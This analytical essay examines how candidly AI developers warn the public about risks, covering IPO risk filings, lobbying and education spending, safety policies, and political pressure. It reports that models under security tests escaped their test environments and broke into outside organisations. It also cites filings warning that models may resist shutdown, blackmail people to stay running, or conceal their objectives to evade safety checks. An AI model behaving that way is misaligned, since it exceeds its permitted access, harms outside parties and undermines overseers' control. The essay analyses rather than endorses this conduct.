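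The June essay is harder to explain as an attempt at regulatory capture. A company that wanted only friendly supervision would be unlikely to propose giving the government power to block its products, unless it expected its rivals' products to be blocked more often.

**Marketing.** Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, said that the talk of slowing down "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to answer a public backlash. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an AFP story from June, notes that both companies had just filed preliminary applications to sell shares to the public. On this account, the companies use their warnings to look careful. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in a 2025 analysis that talk of existential risk also helps attract customers and investment by portraying flawed systems as all-powerful.

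If Marcus is right, the warnings should peak when a company wants money and fade afterwards. Wilcox (2026) reports in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, a hostile column on a conservative site, that Anthropic's shares began trading in November, the month Amodei published his second pacing essay. So the warnings had not faded by then, but a few weeks is too short a test, and a listed company still cares about its share price. The risk warnings in the share-offering document cannot settle the matter either, because the law requires a company to list its risks there whatever its motives.

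Some critics say that warnings about future AI risks distract from present harms. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, says that the real danger lies "in the present", in job losses, surveillance and concentrated power. Developers also list job losses and concentrated power among the risks, so she disagrees with them partly about timing. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complains that existential risk has again pushed aside existing dangers, and points out that military AI systems already kill people. Both would expect companies to speak most freely about harms that nobody can yet blame on them. Their criticism assumes that hearing about distant dangers makes people pay less attention to present ones, which researchers can test by experiment.

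### How a company can warn a lot and prepare nobody

Some critics accuse developers of fear-mongering, and others accuse them of neglecting the public. Both can be right, because a warning that helps the company may do nothing for the people who hear it.

Suppose a developer spends $20m on essays, interviews and lobbying, and the resulting laws are worth $100m to it. It has warned the public a great deal and made a profit. The same developer may still refuse to pay for the $50m campaign in the earlier example, which would not help bring about those laws. It can therefore under-invest in preparing people no matter how much it spends on warning them.

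The warnings could even do harm. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs an advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk served to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up. If he is right, people who hear that the companies are dealing with the problem may put less pressure on legislators to act.

The two accusations conflict in one respect. If warnings attract customers, as the marketing charge implies, the lone developer in the earlier example would not lose sales by warning the public and would at least recover the cost of the campaign. Both accusations can therefore be true only if some kinds of warning attract customers and others don't. An investor who hears that AI could soon take over the internet may conclude that the product is powerful. A bank customer who learns that criminals used a particular company's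 model to imitate her son's voice is likely to think worse of that company. A company that follows its interests would issue many sweeping warnings about AI's power but few about specific harms involving its own products.

### Risks that may be overstated

If AI is much less dangerous than the companies claim, the public has little to prepare for, and a developer that spends nothing on preparing people may be spending the right amount. Sacks also leans toward this view. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear was "becoming a panic", that politicians had an incentive to amplify it before an election, and that the risks could be managed.

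LeCun's scepticism is technical. He has long argued that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, will not lead to human-level intelligence. Many researchers shared this doubt in early 2025. AI Now Institute cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of nearly 500 respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The survey predates the agents of 2026, and many dangers, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents, do not depend on artificial general intelligence.

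The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt inventions much more slowly than laboratories produce them. Later that year they restated their case, stressing that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when companies develop it, so society has many chances to intervene. The Hugging Face break-in complicates this argument because one of the models involved was still in internal testing. They could reply that OpenAI had in effect deployed the model by letting it act on a network.

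Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks whatever their cause. Their view is a much stronger argument against frightening people about superintelligence than against preparing them for outages and fraud. In the earlier example, even if the risks were so exaggerated that the campaign brought only a tenth of its supposed benefit, that $100m would still exceed the $50m cost, as long as the campaign did not drive customers away from AI.

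People who think the risks are overstated would expect the companies to act as if they were not very worried, and there is some evidence that they do. AFP reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing new models roughly every four to six weeks, and Karpf says that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. But a frightened company might do the same if it expected its rivals to carry on regardless.

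### The wrong messenger

Holden Karnofsky takes the risks of advanced AI seriously but doubts that AI companies should be the ones to publicise them. In his 2023 Cold Takes post *What AI companies can do today to help*, he lists raising awareness of AI with governments and the public among the measures he is less excited about. He does not think these measures are all bad, but he doubts that any of them is crucial.

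Karnofsky's argument about hype helps explain why. He feared that people would draw the wrong lesson from hype, though some had told him it was useful because it helped society understand what was coming. Anyone can grasp that AI is powerful and scary, but the subtler risks are harder to grasp and take seriously, so an ambitious listener may decide "that people like me are the ones to build it". More money and careless companies then enter the race, which leaves everyone less time for safety research, standards and security. A company that publicises AI to prepare people could therefore leave them less time to prepare.

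He admitted that the case was not clear-cut. He answered the objection that it was already too late to avoid hype by saying that investment still had plenty of room to grow. He was right about that, as Wilcox puts Anthropic's value at its stock-market debut at roughly $1.5 trillion. How much warnings contributed is much less clear, since useful products attract money too. Amodei concedes part of the point when he writes that being the leading company gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the field.

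Karnofsky discloses that his wife works at Anthropic and owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so his advice that such companies say less does not obviously conflict with his household's interests. He does offer a useful test for when a company presents a decision as good for humanity, which is to ask whether a wish for commercial success could justify it equally well. Some passages in Amodei's essays pass this test, such as the one about AI companies as a danger, but it is harder to tell whether the plan to give evaluators desks at Anthropic does.

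He doubts that the companies are the right messengers, but he hopes public understanding of the key risks will grow over time. He adds in a footnote that companies sometimes behave responsibly because it is good for their image, so they might do so more often if more people were concerned. If so, an informed public would make developers safer, which is a reason for someone who isn't selling a model to inform it.

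### Where the predictions conflict

Much of what developers do fits several of these views at once. A sincere company and a self-interested one could both publish an alarming essay, ask for regulation and pause a training run. They should behave differently when candour harms their interests. A sincere company would keep describing its own models' failures after selling its shares and while politicians attacked it, whereas one that warned for gain would stop or make only general statements about the future.

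Amodei expects warnings to build support for a slower pace, while Karnofsky expects the publicity to bring in money and rivals. Both effects could occur, and preparedness depends on which comes first.

The size of the risks will stay in dispute for years. Three narrower questions divide these views, and evidence can already say something about each:

1. Do developers give the public specific information and practical help, or mostly general warnings?
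2. Does a developer that is frank about its own models lose customers, investors and political support, or gain them?
3. Do people who hear more about AI risks become better able to protect themselves and take part in decisions, or only more worried?

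## What developers tell the public and what they spend on it

In 2026 frontier developers published a lot of specific information about AI risk, mostly for investors, regulators and specialists. Anyone could download it, but it included very little advice for ordinary readers on what to do. How much a company revealed also depended on which omissions the law could punish.

### What Anthropic told investors

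Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. The S-1 includes a section on risk factors, which tells investors what could harm the company. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (September 2026) tries to draft this section for Anthropic, to explore how the company's lawyers might handle human extinction.

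Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. Anthropic's section would take about five hours to read at an ordinary pace.

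Much of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing covers ordinary business problems. Key staff might leave, a large customer might cancel, or a disaster in Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips. Other passages have few precedents. Anthropic writes that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people turn them into weapons or let them act with little supervision. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a warning that models might resist being shut down, or blackmail people to stay in operation. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also admits it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate.

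Some of the admissions are more specific than typical public warnings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic as saying its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company says its ability to measure how far a model follows its developer's intentions "may decline as a result". Anthropic's models also write much of its code and increasingly carry out its safety research, so a misbehaving model could undermine the work meant to catch it.

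In a document for prospective investors, Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. This warning matters most to people who will never buy the shares. If it is right, the patients and shopkeepers in the hospital example cannot count on full compensation, and a mayor should plan for the city to bear some of the losses.

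Anthropic also tells investors that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models did no harm. This supports the assumption, in the earlier example of a $50m public campaign, that each developer would gain something if society coped better with an attack, but it doesn't show how large the gain would be. This shared risk also gives every developer a reason to keep its own accidents quiet, since an accident at one company can lead to regulation of all of them.

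### Why securities law produces candour

A company is unusually frank in an S-1 because leaving out something important can cost it a lot of money. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over such an omission without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Later filings carry legal risks too. In 2021, a US appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, over quarterly reports that omitted a privacy flaw the company already knew about.

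Suppose a company is selling $50bn of shares, and including a frank paragraph about rogue AI would cost it $50m by lowering the price 0.1%. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of an accident that would halve the value of the shares. If the company has left the paragraph out, the buyers could try to recover $25bn, so the omission has an expected cost of $250m. The lawyers will include the paragraph, as they would for any such risk with a probability above 0.2%.

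The same arithmetic makes the warnings hard to interpret. Listing extinction as a risk tells investors that the company's lawyers thought it worth mentioning, but almost nothing about how likely it is. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks when they go public.

Zvi Mowshowitz read Anthropic's S-1 closely and thinks it plays down the danger "quite a lot". He notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of controlling the company's models as ordinary engineering. In his view, Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. He also thinks the company understates how much it would give up for safety.

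Both descriptions of the filing can be true, because its length reflects legal caution, while Mowshowitz is judging how strongly it states the worst risk. In the S-1, Anthropic describes what AI systems could do, but Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who read only the filing could easily think the chief executive was less worried than he is.

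Securities law also requires companies to disclose risks to the investment, so an S-1 describes harm to the public as a cause of lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. The company doesn't have to explain how a hospital, for example, should prepare.

### What large listed companies acknowledge

Anthropic's S-1 covers only one company, at the moment when it had most reason to list every risk. *Unmitigated?*, a study from MIT FutureTech, covers the 100 largest listed companies in the world and a random 100 from the next 900. The researchers collected 539 of these companies' public documents and checked whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. A language model made the initial classifications, and people reviewed every one. The standard was low, because a company only had to recognise that a risk existed or was relevant to it.

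Even so, 32 of the top 100 companies acknowledged no AI risk. None of the 100 mentioned that AI could concentrate power in a few hands or that competition could push developers to neglect safety, although a panel of 272 experts had rated both among the most severe risks. Across all the risks on the list, the study found no relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it.

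Thirteen of the top 100 companies develop general-purpose AI, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of the thirteen (85%) acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. With so few companies, two more would have doubled the second figure, but a gap of nine is hard to attribute to chance or a missed document.

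Legal liability may explain part of the gap. A company can already be sued if its recruitment software discriminates against women, and its lawyers know what such a case looks like, but there is no comparable body of law for misalignment. The researchers add that companies tend to report the risks that threaten their own finances.

The study leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed when the researchers drew their sample in December 2025. Both talk about misalignment more than almost anyone, so the 15% figure cannot represent frontier developers as a group. The researchers also collected most of the documents in January and February 2026, months before four developers revealed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

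*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 30,000 10-K filings, the annual reports that public companies must submit to the SEC. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. But the average company had only 2.7 separate sentences on the subject in 2024, and many disclosures were generic or gave no detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. The most common risks were legal and competitive, such as new regulation or a rival that adopts AI faster.

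A closer reading of 50 companies' filings did turn up risks that matter to the public, including fraud and cyberattacks. But a warning that criminals may use AI to defraud the company could leave its customers unaware that someone may impersonate the company over the phone.

The AI Safety Index provides some of the missing information about the unlisted developers. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of much more capable systems. The institute wants developers to slow down, so it is not neutral, and the grades predate the incidents of 2026.

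The index rewards companies for disclosing information, so a developer could improve its grade by publishing a safety framework that only a few hundred specialists read. Nobody grades developers on how many people know what to do in an outage.

### When the public heard about the 2026 incidents

A company's candour is easier to judge from how it handles an incident than from a list of hypothetical dangers, because it knows something definite and has to decide whom to tell. Four developers faced this decision in the summer of 2026, after their models had entered other organisations' systems during security tests. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives most of the dates for OpenAI, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the company's own timeline. The dates for Google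 and Meta come from The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* and ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The testing firm Irregular had taken part in evaluations for all four developers.

| Developer | When it learned | Whom it told directly | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 July | Hugging Face, about ten days after the intrusion | 21 July, from OpenAI |
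| Anthropic | 24 July | Irregular and the three affected organisations, on 27 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Meta | Late July, from Irregular | Irregular says the affected organisations heard during the investigation | Early August, from Meta |
| Google | Late July, from Irregular | The three affected firms and federal authorities | 18 September, after inquiries by the Wall Street Journal |

OpenAI told the public one day after learning of its role, Anthropic six days after, and Google about seven weeks after. Measuring from that day favors companies that monitor their models badly, because they learn of incidents late. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, more than three months before the company told the public. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test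 were reaching the open internet, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI told the public about eight weeks after the first of these warnings.

The companies also differed in how likely they were to be found out. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, so OpenAI could hardly have counted on staying anonymous. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic could have told them privately and hoped the story would not spread, so its decision to publish is better evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, though only after a researcher had resigned over safety concerns.

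OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. After reviewing about 141,000 test runs, Anthropic urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's disclosure thus led to safety information about a rival's models. The public benefited, but nobody paid OpenAI for this. According to the economic argument, companies will undervalue such benefits.

Google said it did not need to announce its incidents because the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it detected that it was inside a real company's systems. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its software. The defence has some merit, since Google told the firms that needed to protect themselves and the public could have done nothing useful with the news.

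But people who are deciding whether developers can contain their models also need to hear about failures that did no harm. Aviation investigators study near misses for the same reason. In August, legislators and journalists were debating the break-ins at three companies without knowing there had been a fourth.

The theory of unravelling predicts that people will treat silence as a bad sign. To do so here, observers would have needed to know that Google used the same testing firm and to ask what had happened in its tests, as a newspaper eventually did.

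Information released quickly is not necessarily useful to the public. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for more detail, and that the company had promised a technical report of its "learnings for everyone". The report, published on 26 August, is 37 pages long, and the analysis by METR and Redwood Research is 91. Most families would struggle to use either document to find out whether the same thing could happen to their bank.

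### Money for politics and promotion

Spending shows whom a company most wants to persuade. The largest AI super PAC, Leading the Future, reported raising $125m in 2025. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's backers include the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours candidates who want one national AI policy instead of separate state laws. In November 2025, Build American AI, an advocacy group linked to the super PAC, announced a $10m advertising campaign for a national policy.

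The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65m of its own money on state elections. In the same month, Anthropic gave $20m to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who want more safeguards on AI. Anthropic said the group would also educate the public about AI, so the gift counts partly as political spending and partly as spending on public education.

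Developers can reach a mass audience when they want to. Anthropic and OpenAI both bought advertisements during the 2026 Super Bowl, when thirty seconds cost an average of about $8m. Anthropic used its slot to promise not to put advertising in Claude.

Political advertising can inform people. Voters who see advertisements both for and against AI regulation learn that there is a choice, which is part of having a say. But campaigns choose facts that help their candidates and concentrate on places with competitive seats. They are also unlikely to explain practical matters such as how to recognise a cloned voice.

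### Courses, grants and an institute

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all pay for education about AI, and most of it teaches people to use AI tools. OpenAI runs a free online academy and said in September 2025 that it aimed to certify ten million Americans in AI skills by 2030. Google promised $1bn over three years for AI training at American universities, including the value of its own products. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic together pledged $23m to a centre where the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, trains teachers to use AI in their work.

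These programmes help prepare people for one risk of advanced AI, which is losing their jobs. A bookkeeper who learns to work with AI may keep her job longer or find another more easily. The programmes do much less to prepare people for a power cut, a fraudulent phone call or a vote on AI policy. They also create customers, so a developer would have reason to pay for them even if it had no interest in the public's safety.

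Anthropic's AI Fluency course goes somewhat further. The course, which two university professors created with the company, teaches four skills: delegation, description, discernment and diligence. Delegation and description help people get better results from a model. Discernment means judging the quality of its output, and diligence means taking responsibility for how one uses it. Learning to doubt a confident answer is part of learning whom to believe, although the course covers working with an AI system rather than withstanding an attack by one.

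The OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund comes closer to paying for public understanding itself. The foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced the $50m fund in 2025 and named AI literacy and public understanding as one of its aims, alongside community innovation and economic opportunity. In December it awarded $40.5m to 208 non-profit organisations, an average of about $195,000 each. The recipients may spend the money as they see fit, so a youth charity could use its grant to teach teenagers about deepfakes or to pay the rent. They don't have to promote OpenAI's products, but the total is a poor guide to how much they spent on explaining risks.

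In March 2026 Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute, led by Jack Clark, to tell the outside world what the company learns. The institute brings together Anthropic's research on dangerous capabilities and on AI's effects on society and the economy. Of these projects, it is the most relevant to the complaint that developers keep their early knowledge to themselves. Its work can help economists and labour ministries anticipate job losses, but workers such as bookkeepers will hear about them in time only if somebody else passes the findings on.

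Anthropic made a larger promise in the S-1, committing $200m to working with governments on how AI is changing economies and societies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Like most of Anthropic's spending on the subject, this money reaches the public through institutions. It could lead to better retraining schemes or unemployment insurance, which would protect workers even if they had never read about AI.

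Developers' advice on cyberattacks follows the same pattern. An August 2026 letter on cyberdefence was addressed to organisations. Starting with them is sensible because they can repair their own software, but the letter has no advice for households, so others would have to provide it.

### What the spending figures can and cannot show

Leading the Future's $125m is about three times the $40.5m in grants from the People-First AI Fund, but this ratio doesn't show how the industry divides its spending between politics and public understanding. Much of the super PAC's money comes from investors and individuals, and Brockman's donations are not OpenAI's spending. Replacing the $40.5m with Anthropic's $200m would make spending on public understanding look larger than spending on politics, but the $200m is a commitment, and it pays for research and policy work that most people will never see.

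The education totals also have problems. Google counts free access to its products as part of a $1bn programme, but providing that access may cost it far less than the price it puts on them. A five-year pledge also can't be compared directly with a single year's fundraising. On the other hand, the totals leave out the salaries of people who write system cards and incident reports, which may be the most useful information that developers publish.

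Even complete and accurate spending figures would not show how well the spending prepared the public. A $100,000 grant to a trusted local radio station could prepare more people than a $10m advertising campaign, but nobody has published a measure of preparedness that would allow the comparison.

The programmes with named budgets mostly pay for AI skills, research or grants with no fixed purpose, and none is designed to teach households how to cope with a large AI-enabled attack.

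Lack of money does not explain the omission. Hindustan Times puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3bn, or about $90m a day. Its gift to Public First Action was worth a little over five hours of revenue, and the hypothetical $50m campaign would cost about thirteen hours of revenue. If Anthropic declines to run such a campaign, it is more likely to be worried about how customers, investors or politicians would react.

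## Whether competitors, investors and politicians punish candour

The argument that developers under-invest in preparing the public depends on the assumption that candour harms them. In the invented example of the $50m campaign, the lone developer lost $65m of profit to silent rivals, and without that loss it would have broken even. Real evidence is hard to interpret because the developers that warn most have also done other things that make enemies. Anthropic, for example, has supported regulation, refused terms that the Pentagon wanted, and called for slower development. Anyone who wants to show that candour harms developers has to separate its effects from those of these other acts.

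### What competition did to Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, relied on if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards, whatever its rivals did.

Anthropic gave up part of this in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now lists the measures it plans to carry out regardless of other companies separately from those it thinks the whole industry should carry out, which it will not promise to do alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that some of the industry-wide measures used to be Anthropic's own commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who doubted in 2023 that AI companies should publicise the risks, led the rewrite.

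Anthropic's explanation resembles the prisoner's dilemma among the five developers. It argues that if one careful company paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet.

An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay. Suppose the company is about to finish a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one year, and it can't make a strong argument that the model is safe.

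- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make the argument or no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If a careless competitor is level with it, it makes no promise to delay.

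So the condition is looser than "we will pause if they pause", and it does not cover the situation that would worry the public most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments about competitors.

All this concerns safeguards and delays, but Anthropic promised more candour than before. It said it would publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models mean that it adds little to the total. If part of its justification for going ahead is that rivals have such models, it must also describe what it did to raise public awareness of the danger. A company that expected publishing to hurt it as much as pausing would probably not have made this trade.

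The promise still allows Anthropic to redact trade secrets, including how it trains its models. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer only when a report covers a model as capable as the one in the example and omits too much for readers to judge the risk. No model met that capability standard in February. Competition therefore seems to discourage publishing technical detail much more than publishing a general assessment of risk.

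In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave two reasons besides the difficulty of acting alone: an "anti-regulatory political climate" and tests that often gave no clear answer. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Even an honest developer cannot give the public a clear warning when its evidence is this unclear, whether or not it has rivals.

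Going first did not always hurt Anthropic. Within months of its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. This is some evidence against the assumption that rivals exploit whoever moves first, although a published framework is much easier to copy than a pause.

Competition can also reduce how much a company knows about the risks of its models, and so how much it can disclose. In 2024 OpenAI gave its staff only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2024). A developer that tests in a hurry may miss the most important danger, and so leave it out even if it publishes everything it found.

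### Fast growth alongside loud warnings

Anthropic's sales are the best evidence that candour does developers little harm. The company, founded in 2021, took in $16.3bn in the first half of 2026. Investors put $65bn into it that year at a valuation of $965bn, and it listed on the stock market in November at roughly $1.5tn. By then it had disclosed several break-ins by its own models and published 93 pages of risk factors. If buyers and investors severely punished candour, Anthropic should have found it much harder to grow.

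These figures don't show that candour costs a company nothing. Suppose a company's revenue rises from $4bn to $20bn in a year in which its chief executive keeps warning of catastrophe. If revenue would have reached $22bn without the warnings, they cost the company $2bn, and if it would have reached only $18bn, they earned it $2bn. The company's accounts would look the same either way. We can't observe what Anthropic's revenue would have been without its warnings, and its rivals are a poor comparison because they sell different products to different customers and some of their leaders warn too.

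Business customers may even read warnings as a mark of care. A bank that buys a coding agent has to answer to its own regulator if the agent goes wrong, so it may prefer a supplier that explains how its product can fail. The same bank might react very differently if the supplier announced that last week's model had copied a client's files. Revenue reflects the combined effect of general warnings and reports of specific incidents, and developers have most reason to avoid the incident reports.

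The break-ins of 2026 could be a better test, because Google disclosed its incidents weeks after the other three developers disclosed theirs. If customers punish disclosure, some should have moved to Google in August, and perhaps moved back after Google's disclosure. The developers could check this in their sales records.

Stock prices offer a little more evidence. They fell on 14 September, two days after Amodei called for slower development. The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’: Trump dismisses AI danger warnings as a hoax* (2026) attributes the drop to news that AI growth might slow, which would reduce demand for chips and data centres. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* says more loosely that anxiety about AI contributed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares at the time, so the shares that fell were other companies', and investors were reacting to a proposal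 to slow down as much as to a warning. A developer could still bear some of the loss, because it needs chips and data centres from companies that would lose business. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the risks overblown.

Now that Anthropic is publicly traded, its shareholders can react to a frank essay within minutes, and the company will know how much its value fell that day.

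### What the Trump administration did to developers that warn

David Sacks's attack on Anthropic in October 2025 is the usual example of political punishment for candour. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, but he also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks might not have attacked a company that published the same essay but stayed out of state politics.

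The attack came with no fine or lost contract, and the company had defenders. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, spoke up for it. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes dismissing talk of safety as a commercial tactic as convenient for people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. But an attack can influence how a company talks even without a penalty, and Anthropic's leaders took care to stress how much they agreed with the administration. Clark said the company was "extremely lined up" with it in many areas, as The Decoder reported, and Amodei aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance.

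The Pentagon went beyond criticism and tried to label Anthropic a security risk, which could hurt a company far more than an angry post. But that dispute was about what the armed forces could do with Claude. Anthropic had refused a Pentagon demand, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting the company. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that the letter described the demand as permission to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. A company that had never warned anyone about AI would probably have provoked the same anger by refusing. Perhaps officials were harsher because they already disliked Anthropic's warnings, but the dispute over military use is enough to explain their conduct.

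Restrictions on new models also put pressure on developers. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers because officials thought it had similar capabilities. OpenAI faced these restrictions even though its president is a leading backer of the largest super PAC that opposes state AI laws, so the government does not seem to have chosen its targets by how much they warned about AI risks.

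This case still matters for candour because, if officials restrict models that look dangerous, a developer that publishes alarming test results may give them a reason to restrict its own. If a suspension cut Anthropic's revenue of about $90m a day by a tenth for three weeks, the company would lose about $190m, nearly four times the cost of the hypothetical $50m campaign. Nolan writes that the administration acted with few rules and little transparency. A developer therefore can't predict which test result would bring a suspension, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to publish less of everything.

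President Trump gave the most direct reply to a warning in his posts of 14 September. He called the idea that AI would take over the world a "HOAX" and efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that he also claimed his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

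Trump was reacting to a proposal as well as a warning, because Amodei, Altman and Musk had all asked for more government oversight. They don't seem to have lost access to politicians because of their warnings. Altman had met Trump the week before, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said he expected the president to invite AI company leaders to the White House soon. Many Democratic politicians support stronger rules on AI, so the political consequences of a warning depend partly on who holds office. Trump's remarks did not silence Amodei, who published his second essay on pacing in November. They may have silenced executives at other companies, but nobody can measure how many decided not to write.

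### What employees can say

A company's candour also depends on what its staff can say without losing money or their jobs. The 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* followed a dispute at OpenAI. The company had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned, but it dropped that demand in May 2024.

Anthropic now promises in its scaling policy not to use non-disparagement clauses in ways that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Anyone who signs an agreement with a non-disparagement clause may reveal that the clause exists. Staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. It also shares complete risk reports with its regular staff, who can object if they think the public version leaves out too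 much.

These promises meet some of the letter's demands. The signatories also wanted an anonymous channel to regulators and an independent organisation, but Anthropic's reports go to its own executives and, in some cases, a member of its board. The company can also rewrite the policy, as it did in February. Beyond any protection from whistleblower laws, an employee depends on the employer to keep its promises.

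Employees can lose the freedom to publish even when nobody forbids criticism. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. When he left in October 2024, OpenAI broke up the team and moved its members elsewhere. Brundage said he could not easily publish on all the topics that mattered to him, because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its publications from so many angles. His complaint suggests that fame can make a company more cautious about what it publishes, because journalists and politicians treat every paper as an official position.

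In December 2025, Wired reported a similar dispute at OpenAI. The company had reportedly grown reluctant to publish economic research with unwelcome findings, such as evidence on the jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees left over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team felt a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. The team's head, the economist Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, a former political adviser known for damage control.

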